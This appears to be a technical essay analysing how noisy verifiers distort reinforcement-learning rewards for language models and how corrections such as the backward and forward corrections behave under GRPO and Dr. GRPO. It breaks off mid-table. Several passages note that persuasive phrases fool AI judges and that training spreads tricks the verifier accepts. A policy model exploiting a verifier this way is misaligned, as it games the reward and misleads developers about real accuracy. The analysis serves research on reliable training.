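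The damage from labelling mistakes also depends on the base rate. If only 200 of 2,000 random responses are correct, the same 5% rate of mistakes leaves 280 responses labelled correct, and 90 of those labels are wrong. The apparent ρ⁻ is then 38% instead of 10%, while the apparent ρ⁺ is only 2.5%. It makes sense to focus any second round of checking on the rarer class.

Mistakes that the annotators and the verifier share have the opposite effect, making the verifier look better than it is. If the set is still evenly split and the annotators still mislabel 5% of the responses, but their mistakes overlap with the verifier's as much as possible, they label as correct all 20 of the wrong responses that the verifier accepts and label as incorrect 50 of the correct responses that it rejects. The apparent rates are then ρ⁺ = 0 and ρ⁻ = 8%. Annotators could share the verifier's mistakes if they work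 from the same faulty answer key or see its verdict before deciding.

For some tasks, it isn't clear what a right label would be. Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth and assume that annotators agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. They write that where people systematically disagree, the target may have to be a distribution over human judgments, and a single pair of error rates has no obvious meaning.

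### One pair of rates for every question

If errors are class-conditional, the line ρ⁺ + J × r* gives the average reward of any response to any question. In their theory, El Mansouri and colleagues define separate rates for each question, ρ⁺(q) and ρ⁻(q). In their experiments, they estimate one global pair for simplicity and leave rates that vary by question or difficulty to future work.

A global rate is a weighted average. If questions come in several types, and wₖ is the share of all correct responses that belong to type k, then

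ρ⁻ = w₁ρ⁻₁ + w₂ρ⁻₂ + …

The formula for ρ⁺ is the same, except that the weights are shares of the incorrect responses. Suppose a checker rejects 2% of correct answers that are whole numbers and 30% of correct answers that are algebraic expressions. If whole numbers make up 80% of the correct responses in the clean set, the global ρ⁻ is 7.6%. If whole numbers make up half of the correct responses in training, the global ρ⁻ is 16%, even though the checker's error rate on each type is unchanged.

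Even with a fixed set of questions, the weights change as the policy learns. With 100 responses to each type of question, half of them correct, the global ρ⁻ is 16%. If the policy improves to 90 correct on whole numbers and stays at 50 on algebra, ρ⁻ falls to 12%.

How much harm a global pair does depends on what the errors vary with. If they vary only from question to question, the average corrected reward for a response to a type-k question is

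(ρ⁺ₖ + Jₖ × r* − ρ⁺) / J

The constants again cancel within each group, so Dr. GRPO is left with the true signal multiplied by Jₖ/J. If ρ⁺ is 5% for both types and ρ⁻ is 16% overall, that factor is 1.18 for whole numbers and 0.82 for algebra. Training therefore puts too much weight on whole-number questions, but it still favours correct responses within each question as long as Jₖ is positive.

Errors that vary among responses to the same question are more serious. Suppose a verifier accepts correct responses 98% of the time in one format and 70% of the time in another, and accepts wrong responses 90% of the time if they contain a persuasive phrase. (El Mansouri and colleagues mention that "Let's solve this step by step" can fool AI judges.) The backward correction subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, which can't change the order of the average rewards. Whichever two rates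 the developer uses, the persuasive wrong response will still earn more on average than the correct response in the format with the 70% acceptance rate.

El Mansouri and colleagues model each verdict as partly random, with the randomness independent of the question and the response. Under that model, the corrected reward for a correct response averages 1. But a rule-based checker that rejects a correct answer written as 12/36 rejects it every time, so that answer always gets a corrected reward of −ρ⁺/J. The average of 1 then holds only over all correct responses together, and sampling the same answer again doesn't bring its average closer to 1.

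Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and then combining the results. This requires more labels for the same precision, because dividing a clean set among five equal groups makes each group's margin of error about 2.2 times as wide. The developer also has to guess which properties matter. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, points out that rare kinds of example may have higher error rates because they are harder to recognise. In a theoretical model of classifier training, Liu proves that correcting for label errors can, with non-negligible probability, leave larger prediction errors on rare examples than memorising the noisy labels would.

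### Base-rate shift and response shift

The clean set and the policy's outputs can differ in two ways, which are easiest to separate by splitting the joint probability of a verdict and a true reward:

Pr(v, r*) = Pr(v | r*) × Pr(r*)

A base-rate shift, such as a policy getting more answers right, changes Pr(r*) but not the error rates. A response shift changes the error rates, Pr(v | r*), because the policy writes a different kind of correct or incorrect response.

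Lee and colleagues compared five estimators of accuracy in a simulation that varied only the clean set's base rate. The table lists what must stay constant for each estimator to work. Its last two columns, where the right answer is always 50%, give the estimate to expect with large samples at each extreme of that base rate, calculated from the formulas for the same judge (ρ⁺ = 0.3 and ρ⁻ = 0.1).

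| Estimator | Calculation | What must match | Clean set 25% correct | Clean set 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Share of the policy's responses that the judge accepts | Acceptance share and true accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Clean set only | Share of clean responses that are correct | Base rate | 25% | 75% |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI) | Acceptance share plus the clean set's average of r* − v | Average error | 40% | 60% |
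| Conditional calibration | Clean set's Pr(r* \| v) applied to the new verdicts | Pr(r* \| v) | 32% | 66% |
| Rogan–Gladen | (a − ρ⁺)/J | Pr(v \| r*) | 50% | 50% |

Conditional calibration relies on how often an accepted response is correct, which depends on the base rate. PPI fails for a related reason. Let the clean set's accuracy be b₀ and the policy's be b. The shares of responses accepted in the two collections differ by only J(b − b₀). PPI adds this difference to b₀, so its estimate moves only a fraction J of the way from b₀ to b. Its bias is (1 − J)(b₀ − b), which in the example is 0.4 × 25, or 10 percentage points.

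Multiplying the difference in acceptance by 1/J before adding it removes the bias. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that no other multiplier does this, and that the corrected estimator is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Dividing by J makes Rogan–Gladen imprecise, but also keeps it unbiased when the base rate changes.

It gives no protection against a response shift. Suppose that on the policy's outputs the false positive rate exceeds the clean set's by Δ⁺ and the false negative rate by Δ⁻. With J taken from the clean set, the bias of the estimated accuracy is

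[Δ⁺(1 − b) − Δ⁻b] / J

If ρ⁺ rises from 0.22 to 0.32 while the policy is right half the time, a verifier with J = 0.46 will make the policy look 11 points more accurate than it is. With J = 0.9, the same rise would add less than 6 points.

Fiedler studied comparisons in which two models share one clean set, which resembles using labels from an early version of a policy to judge a later one. In simulations, the second model was 5 points more accurate than the first. When the judge's J was 0.3 on the first model's responses and 0.6 on the second's, the corrected comparison was more biased than the uncorrected one. The error can even reverse a comparison. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one model was 4.8 points better than another, but the correction with a shared clean set put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49 points behind).

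Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. The interval must include zero before models can share a clean set, but that isn't sufficient, partly because the two rates can move in opposite directions. If ρ⁺ rises by 0.1 and ρ⁻ falls by 0.1, J doesn't change, but a verifier with J = 0.46 will overstate accuracy by 22 points. The corrected reward would still work under Dr. GRPO, where only J affects the average advantages. J is therefore the right quantity to check over time for training, but not for measuring progress.

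Training also tends to cause response shifts, since it makes whatever the verifier accepts more common. For example, the verifier might accept 2% of ordinary wrong responses and 90% of wrong responses that use some trick. If the trick appears in 1% of the wrong responses in the clean set, ρ⁺ is 2.9%. If training raises that share to 30%, ρ⁺ becomes 28%. A larger clean set from before training would have measured the 2.9% more precisely, but it would not have shown that ρ⁺ would rise to 28%.

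### A verifier that is no better than chance

If J is zero, the verifier's verdicts carry no information for the correction to recover. A verifier with a known negative J would in principle be usable, because dividing by J would reverse its verdicts. But developers only have an estimate of J, and its sign can be wrong. Suppose both error rates are 0.45, so that J is 0.1. With 50 labels per class, the standard error of the estimate is also about 0.1, and roughly one clean set in six would give a negative estimate. The backward correction would then give wrong responses higher rewards than correct ones.

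El Mansouri and colleagues assume that J is positive for every question, which is stronger than assuming it is positive overall. If the answer key is wrong for a question, the checker rejects every correct response and accepts the wrong ones that match the key. J is then negative for that question, but you cannot tell this from a global J of 0.46.

Even when J is clearly positive, dividing by an estimate of it adds a small bias. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with equal error rates and an evenly split clean set, the corrected accuracy is less biased than the raw acceptance share once the total number of labels exceeds about (1 + J)/J². This threshold is about 7 labels when J is 0.46 and 110 when J is 0.1.

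The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less biased than the uncorrected one, but it can have a larger mean squared error, according to a 2003 result from veterinary epidemiology that Fiedler cites. For example, if both error rates are 0.4 and a policy is right 60% of the time, the raw acceptance share is 52%, which is 8 points too low. With 100 labels per class, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 18 points, so the uncorrected figure would usually be closer to the truth.

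### Related labels and a fixed verifier

Errors shared by several responses to the same question don't bias the estimated rates, but they make the usual intervals too narrow. With k responses per question and a correlation of c between errors on the same question, the variance is

1 + (k − 1)c

times what the binomial formula gives. Take 800 correct responses, 8 from each of 100 questions, with c = 0.5. The variance is 4.5 times as large, so the 800 labels are worth about 178 independent ones. If ρ⁻ is 0.32, the real margin is ±0.069 and not ±0.032. Labelling one response to each of many questions is more efficient where a developer has the choice. Otherwise, a bootstrap should resample whole questions, in line with Fiedler's rule of resampling whatever unit the evaluation is built on.

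The error rates are also specific to one verifier. Lee and colleagues assume that the rates carry over from one set of responses to the other because evaluators usually use the same judge and prompting strategy on both. A new prompt, or an update to the model behind an AI judge, changes the rates. The trusted labels remain valid, though, and Fiedler points out that the new rates can be estimated by running the new judge on the responses people have already labelled, without further human labelling.

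A reward model's cut-off needs the same care, because each cut-off has its own pair of rates. If a developer tries many cut-offs on the clean set and reports the highest J, the estimate will be too high, since that J is probably due partly to luck. Suppose a reward model assigns scores at random, so that J is zero at every cut-off. With 100 labels per class, the best cut-off will have an estimated J of about 0.08 on average, and the backward correction would multiply noise by 12. A developer can avoid this bias by choosing the cut-off on half of the clean labels and estimating the rates on the other half, which makes the margins about 1.4 times as wide.

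## How errors in the estimated rates change the training signal

Even if all six assumptions hold, estimates from a few hundred clean labels usually differ from the true rates by a few percentage points. The effect on training depends on how the algorithm uses the corrected rewards. In Dr. GRPO, this error changes only the size of the updates, unless the estimated J is negative. In ordinary GRPO, it usually changes nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the correction.

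### The backward correction

A verdict v averages ρ⁺ over wrong responses and 1 − ρ⁻, which equals ρ⁺ + J, over correct ones. The backward correction moves these averages to 0 and 1:

corrected reward = (v − ρ⁺) / J

For the reward model with ρ⁺ = 0.216 and ρ⁻ = 0.324, J is 0.46, so an accepted response gets 0.784/0.46 = 1.704 and a rejected one gets −0.216/0.46 = −0.470. To prove that the correction is unbiased, weight the two values by how often the verifier accepts and rejects each kind of response:

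- Correct response: [(1 − ρ⁻)(1 − ρ⁺) − ρ⁻ρ⁺] / J = (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) / J = 1
- Wrong response: [ρ⁺(1 − ρ⁺) − (1 − ρ⁺)ρ⁺] / J = 0

Natarajan and colleagues proved this in a more general form, for the loss, which is the penalty a classifier pays for a prediction. They replace the loss with

[(1 − g) × (loss for the observed label) − f × (loss for the opposite label)] / (1 − f − g)

where f is the probability that an example of the observed class gets the wrong label, and g is the same probability for the other class. Putting 1 and 0 in place of the two losses gives the corrected rewards above. *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) applies the same lemma to labels of +1 and −1, where the corrected label is (y − (ρ⁺ − ρ⁻))/J. This is the backward correction on a scale from −1 to 1.

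Wang and colleagues call the corrected reward a surrogate reward, and extend it to rewards with more than two levels by inverting the matrix of error rates. In their notation, e₊ is the chance that a high reward appears as a low one, so despite the plus sign it is the false negative rate, which corresponds to ρ⁻.

### What wrong estimates do to the advantages

Write ρ̂⁺ and ρ̂⁻ for the estimated rates and Ĵ = 1 − ρ̂⁺ − ρ̂⁻ for the estimate of J. Putting them into the correction gives

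average corrected reward = (ρ⁺ − ρ̂⁺)/Ĵ + (J/Ĵ) × r*

The offset (ρ⁺ − ρ̂⁺)/Ĵ is the same for every response, so it disappears when Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean. If v̄ is the share of the group that the verifier accepts, each response's advantage is exactly

(v − v̄) / Ĵ

Suppose the verifier accepts 5 of 8 responses. The table compares the advantages without correction, with correction using the true error rates, and with correction using an incorrect estimate of 0.30 for both rates.

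| Rates used | Ĵ | Accepted responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| ρ⁺ = 0.216, ρ⁻ = 0.324 | 0.46 | +0.815 | −1.359 |
| Both 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.938 | −1.563 |

The wrong estimates make every advantage 15% too large, since 0.46/0.40 is 1.15. The estimate of ρ⁺ is 0.084 too high and that of ρ⁻ is 0.024 too low. Only the sum of the two rates affects the advantages, so a developer who swapped the true rates would get the same advantages as one who entered them correctly.

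Uncorrected training sets Ĵ to 1, as if the verifier made no errors, and its advantages average 0.46 times their clean size. The guarantee for El Mansouri and colleagues' clean set allows Ĵ to be off by up to 23.5%, which would leave the advantages between 0.81 and 1.31 times their clean size. Even a mediocre estimate therefore brings the advantages much closer to their clean size than no correction does.

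El Mansouri and colleagues express the effect of wrong rates as a lower bound on how much a training step improves accuracy. Let M be the number that divides the centred rewards, which is 1 for Dr. GRPO. Their Theorem 5.5 states that estimated rates have the same effect as replacing M with

M′ = (Ĵ/J) × M

The guaranteed improvement is the value of the training objective minus a penalty. For Dr. GRPO with one pair of rates, the penalty is 2 × |J/Ĵ − 1| times the total variation distance between the old and new policies (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of responses). The penalty is zero when the true rates are used, and 0.30 times the distance when both rates are wrongly estimated as 0.30.

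The bound overstates the harm from wrong rates in this case. Under the same assumptions, the objective equals J/Ĵ times the true improvement, so if J and Ĵ have the same sign, a policy scores higher on the objective exactly when it is more accurate. Suppose a step raises accuracy by 2 points and moves the policy a distance of 0.1. With Ĵ = 0.40, the objective is 0.023 and the penalty is 0.030, so the theorem cannot rule out a loss of 0.7 points, even though accuracy rose.

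### A different learning rate or KL weight

One global pair of rates multiplies every Dr. GRPO advantage by the same number, 1/Ĵ. Without a KL penalty, this is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 1/Ĵ. With a KL penalty of weight β, the algorithm maximises

(uncorrected objective)/Ĵ − β × KL

Multiplying this by Ĵ does not change which policy is best, and gives

uncorrected objective − Ĵβ × KL

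A corrected run with Ĵ = 0.46 is therefore equivalent to an uncorrected run with the KL weight multiplied by 0.46 and the learning rate multiplied by 2.17. A developer could make both changes without labelling any responses. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes Cai and colleagues' correction as "effectively a change in learning rate".

Even the effective learning rate may barely change, because most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This division cancels nearly all of a constant factor in the gradient. Without a KL penalty or another term of fixed size, the backward correction with one global pair of rates should therefore have almost no effect in Dr. GRPO.

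With a KL penalty, the scale also affects where training ends up. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO with a fixed penalty settles at a lower accuracy when the rewards are noisy. The corresponding result for Dr. GRPO has a simple form. If the policy is free to choose any probabilities, the best balance between reward and penalty satisfies

odds of a correct response = (starting odds) × exp(J / (Ĵβ))

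If the starting policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time and the penalty is very strong (β = 0.5), accuracy settles at 65% with clean rewards or with a correction that uses the true error rates. Without correction, it settles at 39%. If both rates are misjudged as 0.30, accuracy reaches 71%. The overcorrection raises accuracy above the clean-reward level by weakening the penalty, not by improving the rewards.

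With a more typical KL penalty of β = 0.04, these differences are tiny. Even uncorrected training would end at 99.9% accuracy on a question that the starting policy gets right 1% of the time. Real runs stop long before that, so noise mainly slows them down. Gupta and Joshi point out that the final balance depends on J, so longer training alone may not close the gap between noisy and clean rewards. That is true in principle, but a lower KL weight would close the gap just as well as a correction would.

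If a global correction under Dr. GRPO improves accuracy, the developer therefore needs to compare the result with an uncorrected run whose learning rate and KL weight have also been tuned. Otherwise, the gain might only mean that the original learning rate was too low or the KL weight too high for a verifier with a low J.

The scale also matters when the total reward has several parts. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) trains a model to write database queries, with a reward of −1 for output without the required tags, 0 for a wrong query and 1 for a correct one. If a verifier with J = 0.46 judged the queries, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong ones would shrink to 0.46, while the penalty for missing tags would stay the same. The backward correction would restore the intended balance, and a 15% error in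 the scale would be minor.

### Why standardisation cancels the correction

GRPO subtracts the group mean and then divides by the group's standard deviation, s. Dividing every reward by Ĵ also divides the standard deviation by the absolute value of Ĵ, so the advantage becomes

[(v − v̄)/Ĵ] / [s/|Ĵ|] = ± (v − v̄)/s

with a plus sign if Ĵ is positive and a minus sign if it is negative. In the group with 5 of 8 accepted, s is 0.484. The advantages are +0.775 and −1.291 with no correction, with the true rates and with both rates at 0.30.

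El Mansouri and colleagues recognise this and also ran GRPO with corrected rewards and ordinary standardisation. Such a run should differ from an uncorrected one only by chance and small implementation details. With one reward model, however, the uncorrected run reached 76.5% and the corrected run 72.8%. They take the drop as confirmation that correcting the rewards isn't enough, but their algebra predicts no change. A better reading is that two such runs can differ by almost 4 points for reasons unrelated to the correction. That difference is larger than the gain they report for the full method in the same setting.

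GRPO removes the correction but not the effect of the noise. *Rate or Fate?* shows that the average difference in advantage between correct and wrong responses is J/σ̃, where σ̃ is the standard deviation of the observed verdicts. With a perfect verifier the difference is 1/σ, where σ = √(b(1 − b)) and b is the share of correct responses to that question. The table uses the same reward model and assumes very large groups.

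| Share of correct responses | Difference with a perfect verifier | Difference with J = 0.46 | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.14 | 1.10 | 15% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.05 | 31% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.93 | 46% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 0.95 | 29% |

With a perfect verifier, standardisation gives a question with a 2% success rate more than three times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. A noisy verifier removes most of that extra weight, because its errors keep the standard deviation high even when nearly all responses are wrong. A single change to the learning rate cannot reverse this, because the reduction in weight varies by question.

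The same effect slows the last part of training. In *Rate or Fate?*, the probability of a wrong response eventually falls as 1/t² with a perfect verifier, where t is training time, but only as 1/t when the verifier rejects some correct responses. As accuracy nears 100%, the standard deviation of a perfect verifier's rewards approaches zero, which enlarges the advantages, while false negatives keep a noisy verifier's standard deviation at or above about √(ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻)), here 0.47.

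### The variance estimator Z

To recover the clean GRPO update, the algorithm would have to divide the corrected, centred rewards by σ, the standard deviation of the true rewards. It can't observe σ, so El Mansouri and colleagues estimate its square. They start from the variance of the corrected rewards in the group and subtract the part that the verifier's errors are expected to contribute:

Z = (sample variance of corrected rewards) − [r̄ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − r̄)ρ⁺(1 − ρ⁺)] / J²

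where r̄ is the group's mean corrected reward, and the sample variance divides by the group size minus one. The algorithm corrects each reward, subtracts the group mean and divides by √Z. Gupta and Joshi write that the correction comes after group normalisation, but in El Mansouri and colleagues' algorithm it comes first. It survives because the algorithm uses a different divisor.

With 5 of 8 responses accepted, the sample variance is 1.266 and r̄ is 0.889. Subtracting the two error terms, 0.920 and 0.089, from the variance gives Z = 0.257, so √Z is 0.507. The advantages become +1.61 for accepted responses and −2.68 for rejected ones, about twice those of ordinary GRPO.

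Z is unbiased when the rates are right, but in a small group it can be far from the true variance, which always lies between 0 and 0.25. For the same reward model and a group of 8, it takes these values:

| Accepted responses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.26 | −0.06 | −0.55 |

A negative number has no real square root, so the algorithm takes the square root of the larger of Z and a small positive constant, ε. The advantage then depends heavily on ε. When 7 of 8 responses are accepted, the rejected response has a corrected, centred reward of −1.90. If ε is 0.01, the divisor is 0.1 and the advantage is −19. If ε is one millionth, the advantage is −1,902. Ordinary GRPO would give −2.65. Limiting the size of each gradient step would limit the harm, but one such group could still dominate the batch.

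If the policy answers a question correctly half the time, about 14% of groups of 8 have a negative Z and non-zero advantages. The share is 26% at a 10% success rate and 43% at 98%. The estimator therefore fails most often on very hard and very easy questions, where standardisation also distorts the noisy signal most. El Mansouri and colleagues note that the error in scale shrinks as Z becomes more precise, but that requires groups much larger than 8. Dr. GRPO avoids the problem because it does not need an estimate of σ.

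### Where wrong rates do harm

A developer may estimate separate rates for each type of question, because J varies among types. Type k then gets a scale factor of Jₖ/Ĵₖ, so errors in the estimates change how much each type counts in training. Suppose five types all have a true J of 0.46, and the clean set holds 20 correct and 20 wrong responses of each type. The standard error of each Ĵₖ is then 0.14. A type whose estimate is one standard error too low gets a factor of 1.43, and one whose estimate is one standard error too high gets 0.77. Training would weight the first type almost twice as heavily as the second, whereas a single pair of rates for all types would give them equal weight. Separate rates are worth using only where the real differences in J are larger than the errors in estimating them.

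A negative Ĵ is worse, and GRPO doesn't protect against it, because standardisation cancels the size of Ĵ but keeps its sign. In Dr. GRPO, an estimate slightly above zero can also make the advantages too large, by a factor of five if J is 0.10 and Ĵ is 0.02. Uncorrected training has neither problem, so a developer who is confident that J is positive, but whose interval for J reaches close to zero, is safer leaving the rewards uncorrected and adjusting the learning rate.

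Even with the true rates, corrected rewards are very noisy when J is small. The corrected reward of a correct response has an average of 1 and a variance of ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻)/J². The corrected reward of a wrong response has an average of 0 and a variance of ρ⁺(1 − ρ⁺)/J². For the mathematics reward model, the standard deviations are 1.02 and 0.89, about as large as the difference between the two averages. For the programming reward model in the same study, with J = 0.237, they are 1.78 and 2.11.

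Wang and colleagues prove that the variance of a binary surrogate reward is at most 4/J² when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This bound is loose, because the exact variance is a(1 − a)/J², where a is the acceptance share, and never exceeds 1/(4J²). They also prove that Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action, needs at most on the order of 1/J² times as many samples with surrogate rewards as with true ones. The factor 1/J² is 4.7 for the mathematics reward model and 17.8 for the programming one.

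Dividing by J does not itself cause this problem, because it enlarges the signal and the noise by the same factor and leaves their ratio as it was in the raw verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the variance with a weighted average of the observed and corrected rewards. In Dr. GRPO with a global pair of error rates, this average also changes only the scale. With J = 0.46, an equal mixture multiplies the raw advantages by 1.59 instead of 2.17.

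Errors in ρ̂⁺ matter most when no group average is subtracted from the rewards. Suppose a developer averages the corrected rewards to monitor accuracy, the policy is right half the time, and the verifier accepts 44.6% of the responses. If the developer wrongly estimates both error rates as 0.30, the average corrected reward is (0.446 − 0.30)/0.40, or 36.5%. The same estimates that made the advantages 15% too large make the policy look 13.5 percentage points less accurate than it is. In a game with a reward at every step, a constant offset in the reward can even change the best strategy, because a positive offset rewards the player for prolonging the game.

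An offset can also survive inside a training objective for language models. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) studies an entropy bonus, an extra term that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many different responses. The bonus counts only responses that the verifier accepts. With class-conditional errors, its average is

ρ⁺ × (entropy of all responses) + J × (entropy of correct responses)

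The part multiplied by ρ⁺ encourages variety among wrong responses. It depends on the policy, so subtracting a constant won't remove it. Replacing each verdict with (v − ρ⁺)/J would remove it, but only if the estimate ρ̂⁺ is accurate. If both rates were wrongly estimated as 0.30, the entropy of all responses would get a weight of −0.21, and the bonus would partly discourage variety.

The estimates also become wrong if the true rates change during training, which Egashira and colleagues expect when a policy can learn to trigger or avoid the verifier's errors. If Ĵ stayed fixed at 0.46 while the true J fell to 0.20, Dr. GRPO's advantages would be 0.43 times their clean size. This resembles an unplanned cut in the learning rate, and new labels could correct it. If the true J fell below zero, the old positive Ĵ would leave the update pointing in the wrong direction.

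### The forward correction

The forward correction of Cai and colleagues reweights the terms of the policy gradient. Each term is the direction that would make one response more likely, multiplied by a weight. These directions average to zero over responses sampled from the policy, because the probabilities of all possible responses always sum to one. Adding the same constant to every weight therefore leaves the expected update unchanged.

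This makes it possible to do without ρ⁺. Choose a weight w₁ for accepted responses and w₀ for rejected ones so that correct responses get an average weight of zero:

(1 − ρ⁻)w₁ + ρ⁻w₀ = 0

One solution is w₁ = ρ⁻ and w₀ = −(1 − ρ⁻). The average weight of a wrong response is then

ρ⁺ρ⁻ − (1 − ρ⁺)(1 − ρ⁻) = −J

Correct responses receive an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −J. Adding J to both averages gives J and 0, which are J times the true rewards. The expected update therefore points in the same direction as the update from the true reward and is J times as long. For the mathematics reward model, the weights are 0.324 for an accepted response and −0.676 for a rejected one.

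These weights are the verdict minus a constant, v − (1 − ρ⁻). Using an incorrect estimate ρ̂⁻ changes the constant, so the average weight becomes ρ̂⁻ − ρ⁻ for correct responses and ρ̂⁻ − ρ⁻ − J for wrong ones. The difference is still J, so under class-conditional errors the expected update has the same direction and length for any estimate, even zero.

A bad estimate of ρ⁻ adds noise. The noise is lowest when the constant roughly equals the acceptance share, which a group mean estimates. When the policy is right half the time, the mean squared weight is 0.247 at that value, 0.300 with the true ρ⁻ and 0.453 with ρ̂⁻ = 0.10. The constant 1 − ρ⁻ is the acceptance share of a policy that is always right, so it suits a strong policy better than a weak one.

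Cai and colleagues report that the forward correction is more stable than the backward one under heavier noise. A plausible reason, based on the derivation, is that the forward weights never exceed 1 in size, so a poor verifier produces weak updates, while the backward correction enlarges updates by a factor of 1/Ĵ. Cai and colleagues also describe an appeals mechanism in which a small language model rechecks the rule-based checker's rejections and keeps the estimate of ρ⁻ current. With the weights derived here, a better estimate would reduce the noise in the updates without changing their expected direction.

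In a group-based method, the place where the algorithm applies the weights makes a large difference. If they replace the rewards before Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean, the constant disappears and the result is the uncorrected advantage, v − v̄. Gupta and Joshi describe both of Cai and colleagues' corrections as coming after normalisation. Suppose an algorithm multiplies the centred advantages of accepted responses by x and those of rejected ones by y. The difference between an accepted and a rejected response in the same group is then

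x(1 − v̄) + y v̄

If x and y are equal, this is another constant factor. If they differ, questions gain or lose weight according to how often the verifier accepts their answers. With x = 1 and y = 0.5, the difference is 0.875 when the verifier accepts 2 of 8 responses and 0.625 when it accepts 6. A correction applied this way can therefore change how much the policy learns from each question, as well as the overall learning rate.

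More accurate estimates of the rates would not help when J is negative for some questions. Zhu and Kang trained with wrong answer keys, taken from a model's own mistakes, for half the questions, and gave the forward correction the true noise rates. The correction did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. On a question with a wrong key, ρ⁻ is 1 and J is −ρ⁺, so correcting every question with the same pair of rates, however accurate, still leaves the update pointing towards the wrong answer.

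## Experiments with errors injected on purpose

According to the algebra, random errors mostly slow training, and a correction that uses a single pair of error rates mostly changes the size of the updates. Researchers can test both predictions by deliberately adding errors to the marks of a checker they trust. They then know the true error rates, and they can train a second policy on the unaltered marks and grade both policies with the original checker.

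The simplest way to inject errors is to flip rewards at random. A program changes the reward of a wrong response from 0 to 1 with probability ρ⁺, and the reward of a correct response from 1 to 0 with probability ρ⁻. These errors are class-conditional because their probabilities depend only on whether the response is correct, and their rates stay fixed as the policy changes.

### Random flips with and without correction

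El Mansouri and colleagues injected random flips into Dr. GRPO training on GSM8K at five pairs of rates. They gave the backward correction the true rates, so estimation error did not affect the results. The table shows the percentage of the 1,319 test questions that two small models answered correctly after training.

| ρ⁺, ρ⁻ | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
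|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.0 | 74.33 | – | 65.69 | – |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

At error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the noise lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score by 8.4 points, and the correction recovered 4.7 of them. At 0.4 and 0.5, the noise lowered the score by 26 points, and the correction recovered 8. Some gap should remain even when the error rates are known exactly, because the corrected rewards are still noisy.

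The same team also trained three larger models on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, at two noise levels. Qwen3-4B scored 52.2% without noise, 24.9% with error rates of 0.3 and 0.4, and 31.6% at the same rates with the correction. The same noise barely changed Llama-3.2-3B's score, which was 52.8% without noise, 52.6% with it, and 53.0% with the correction. Across both datasets, the corrected run beat the uncorrected one in all 16 comparisons. Each was a single run, but chance would rarely give such a consistent result.

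In the Llama-3.2-1B column, the corrected runs beat the run without any noise at the three mildest noise levels, by as much as 5.4 points. This is odd because a corrected reward contains no information that the true reward lacks. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularization, which stops the model from fitting its training data too closely. I think it's more likely that the noiseless run was badly tuned.

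They used the same learning rate and KL weight in every run, but the correction rescales the update, so the corrected runs in effect trained with different settings. Two of their other results also suggest that the baseline could have been better. With clean marks, Qwen3-0.6B reached 78.4% under GRPO but only 74.3% under Dr. GRPO, so clean marks can give a better result than the noiseless figure in the table.

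The second result comes from an experiment with clipping, a common limit on how far one update may change a response's probability. The main runs left this limit out. In shorter runs of 50 steps with Llama-3.2-1B at error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, accuracy was 47.0% with neither clipping nor correction, 52.8% with the correction alone, 53.8% with a standard clip alone, and 58.8% with both. El Mansouri and colleagues fairly conclude that clipping does not replace the correction. But clipping, which needs no clean labels, raised accuracy slightly more than the correction did. And after only 50 steps, a run with larger effective updates would be ahead even if both runs were going to finish level. Only a comparison with a well-tuned uncorrected run could show whether the correction helps by accounting for the reward's errors or by making the updates larger.

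The results under ordinary GRPO fit the algebra well. With injected error rates of ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, Qwen3-0.6B scored 75.7% without correction. It scored 75.4% with corrected rewards and the usual standardisation, which should cancel the correction. Dividing by √Z instead gave 77.9%, close to the 78.4% reached without noise. This is encouraging for the variance estimator, but it comes from one run at one pair of error rates.

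### Does J decide the outcome?

*Rate or Fate?* makes a stronger claim about random errors. Let w be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly. In the simplest version of the theory, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, GRPO changes w at the rate

dw/dt = −(learning rate) × (J/σ̃) × [w(1 − w)]²

where σ̃ is the standard deviation of the observed verdicts. Everything on the right except J is positive. If J is above zero, w falls towards zero whatever the noise level. If J is below zero, w rises towards one, and if J is exactly zero, nothing moves except by chance. Noise would then affect the rate of learning but not its fate, hence the title.

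The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, about 10,000 Python problems with unit tests, groups of 8 and no KL penalty. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
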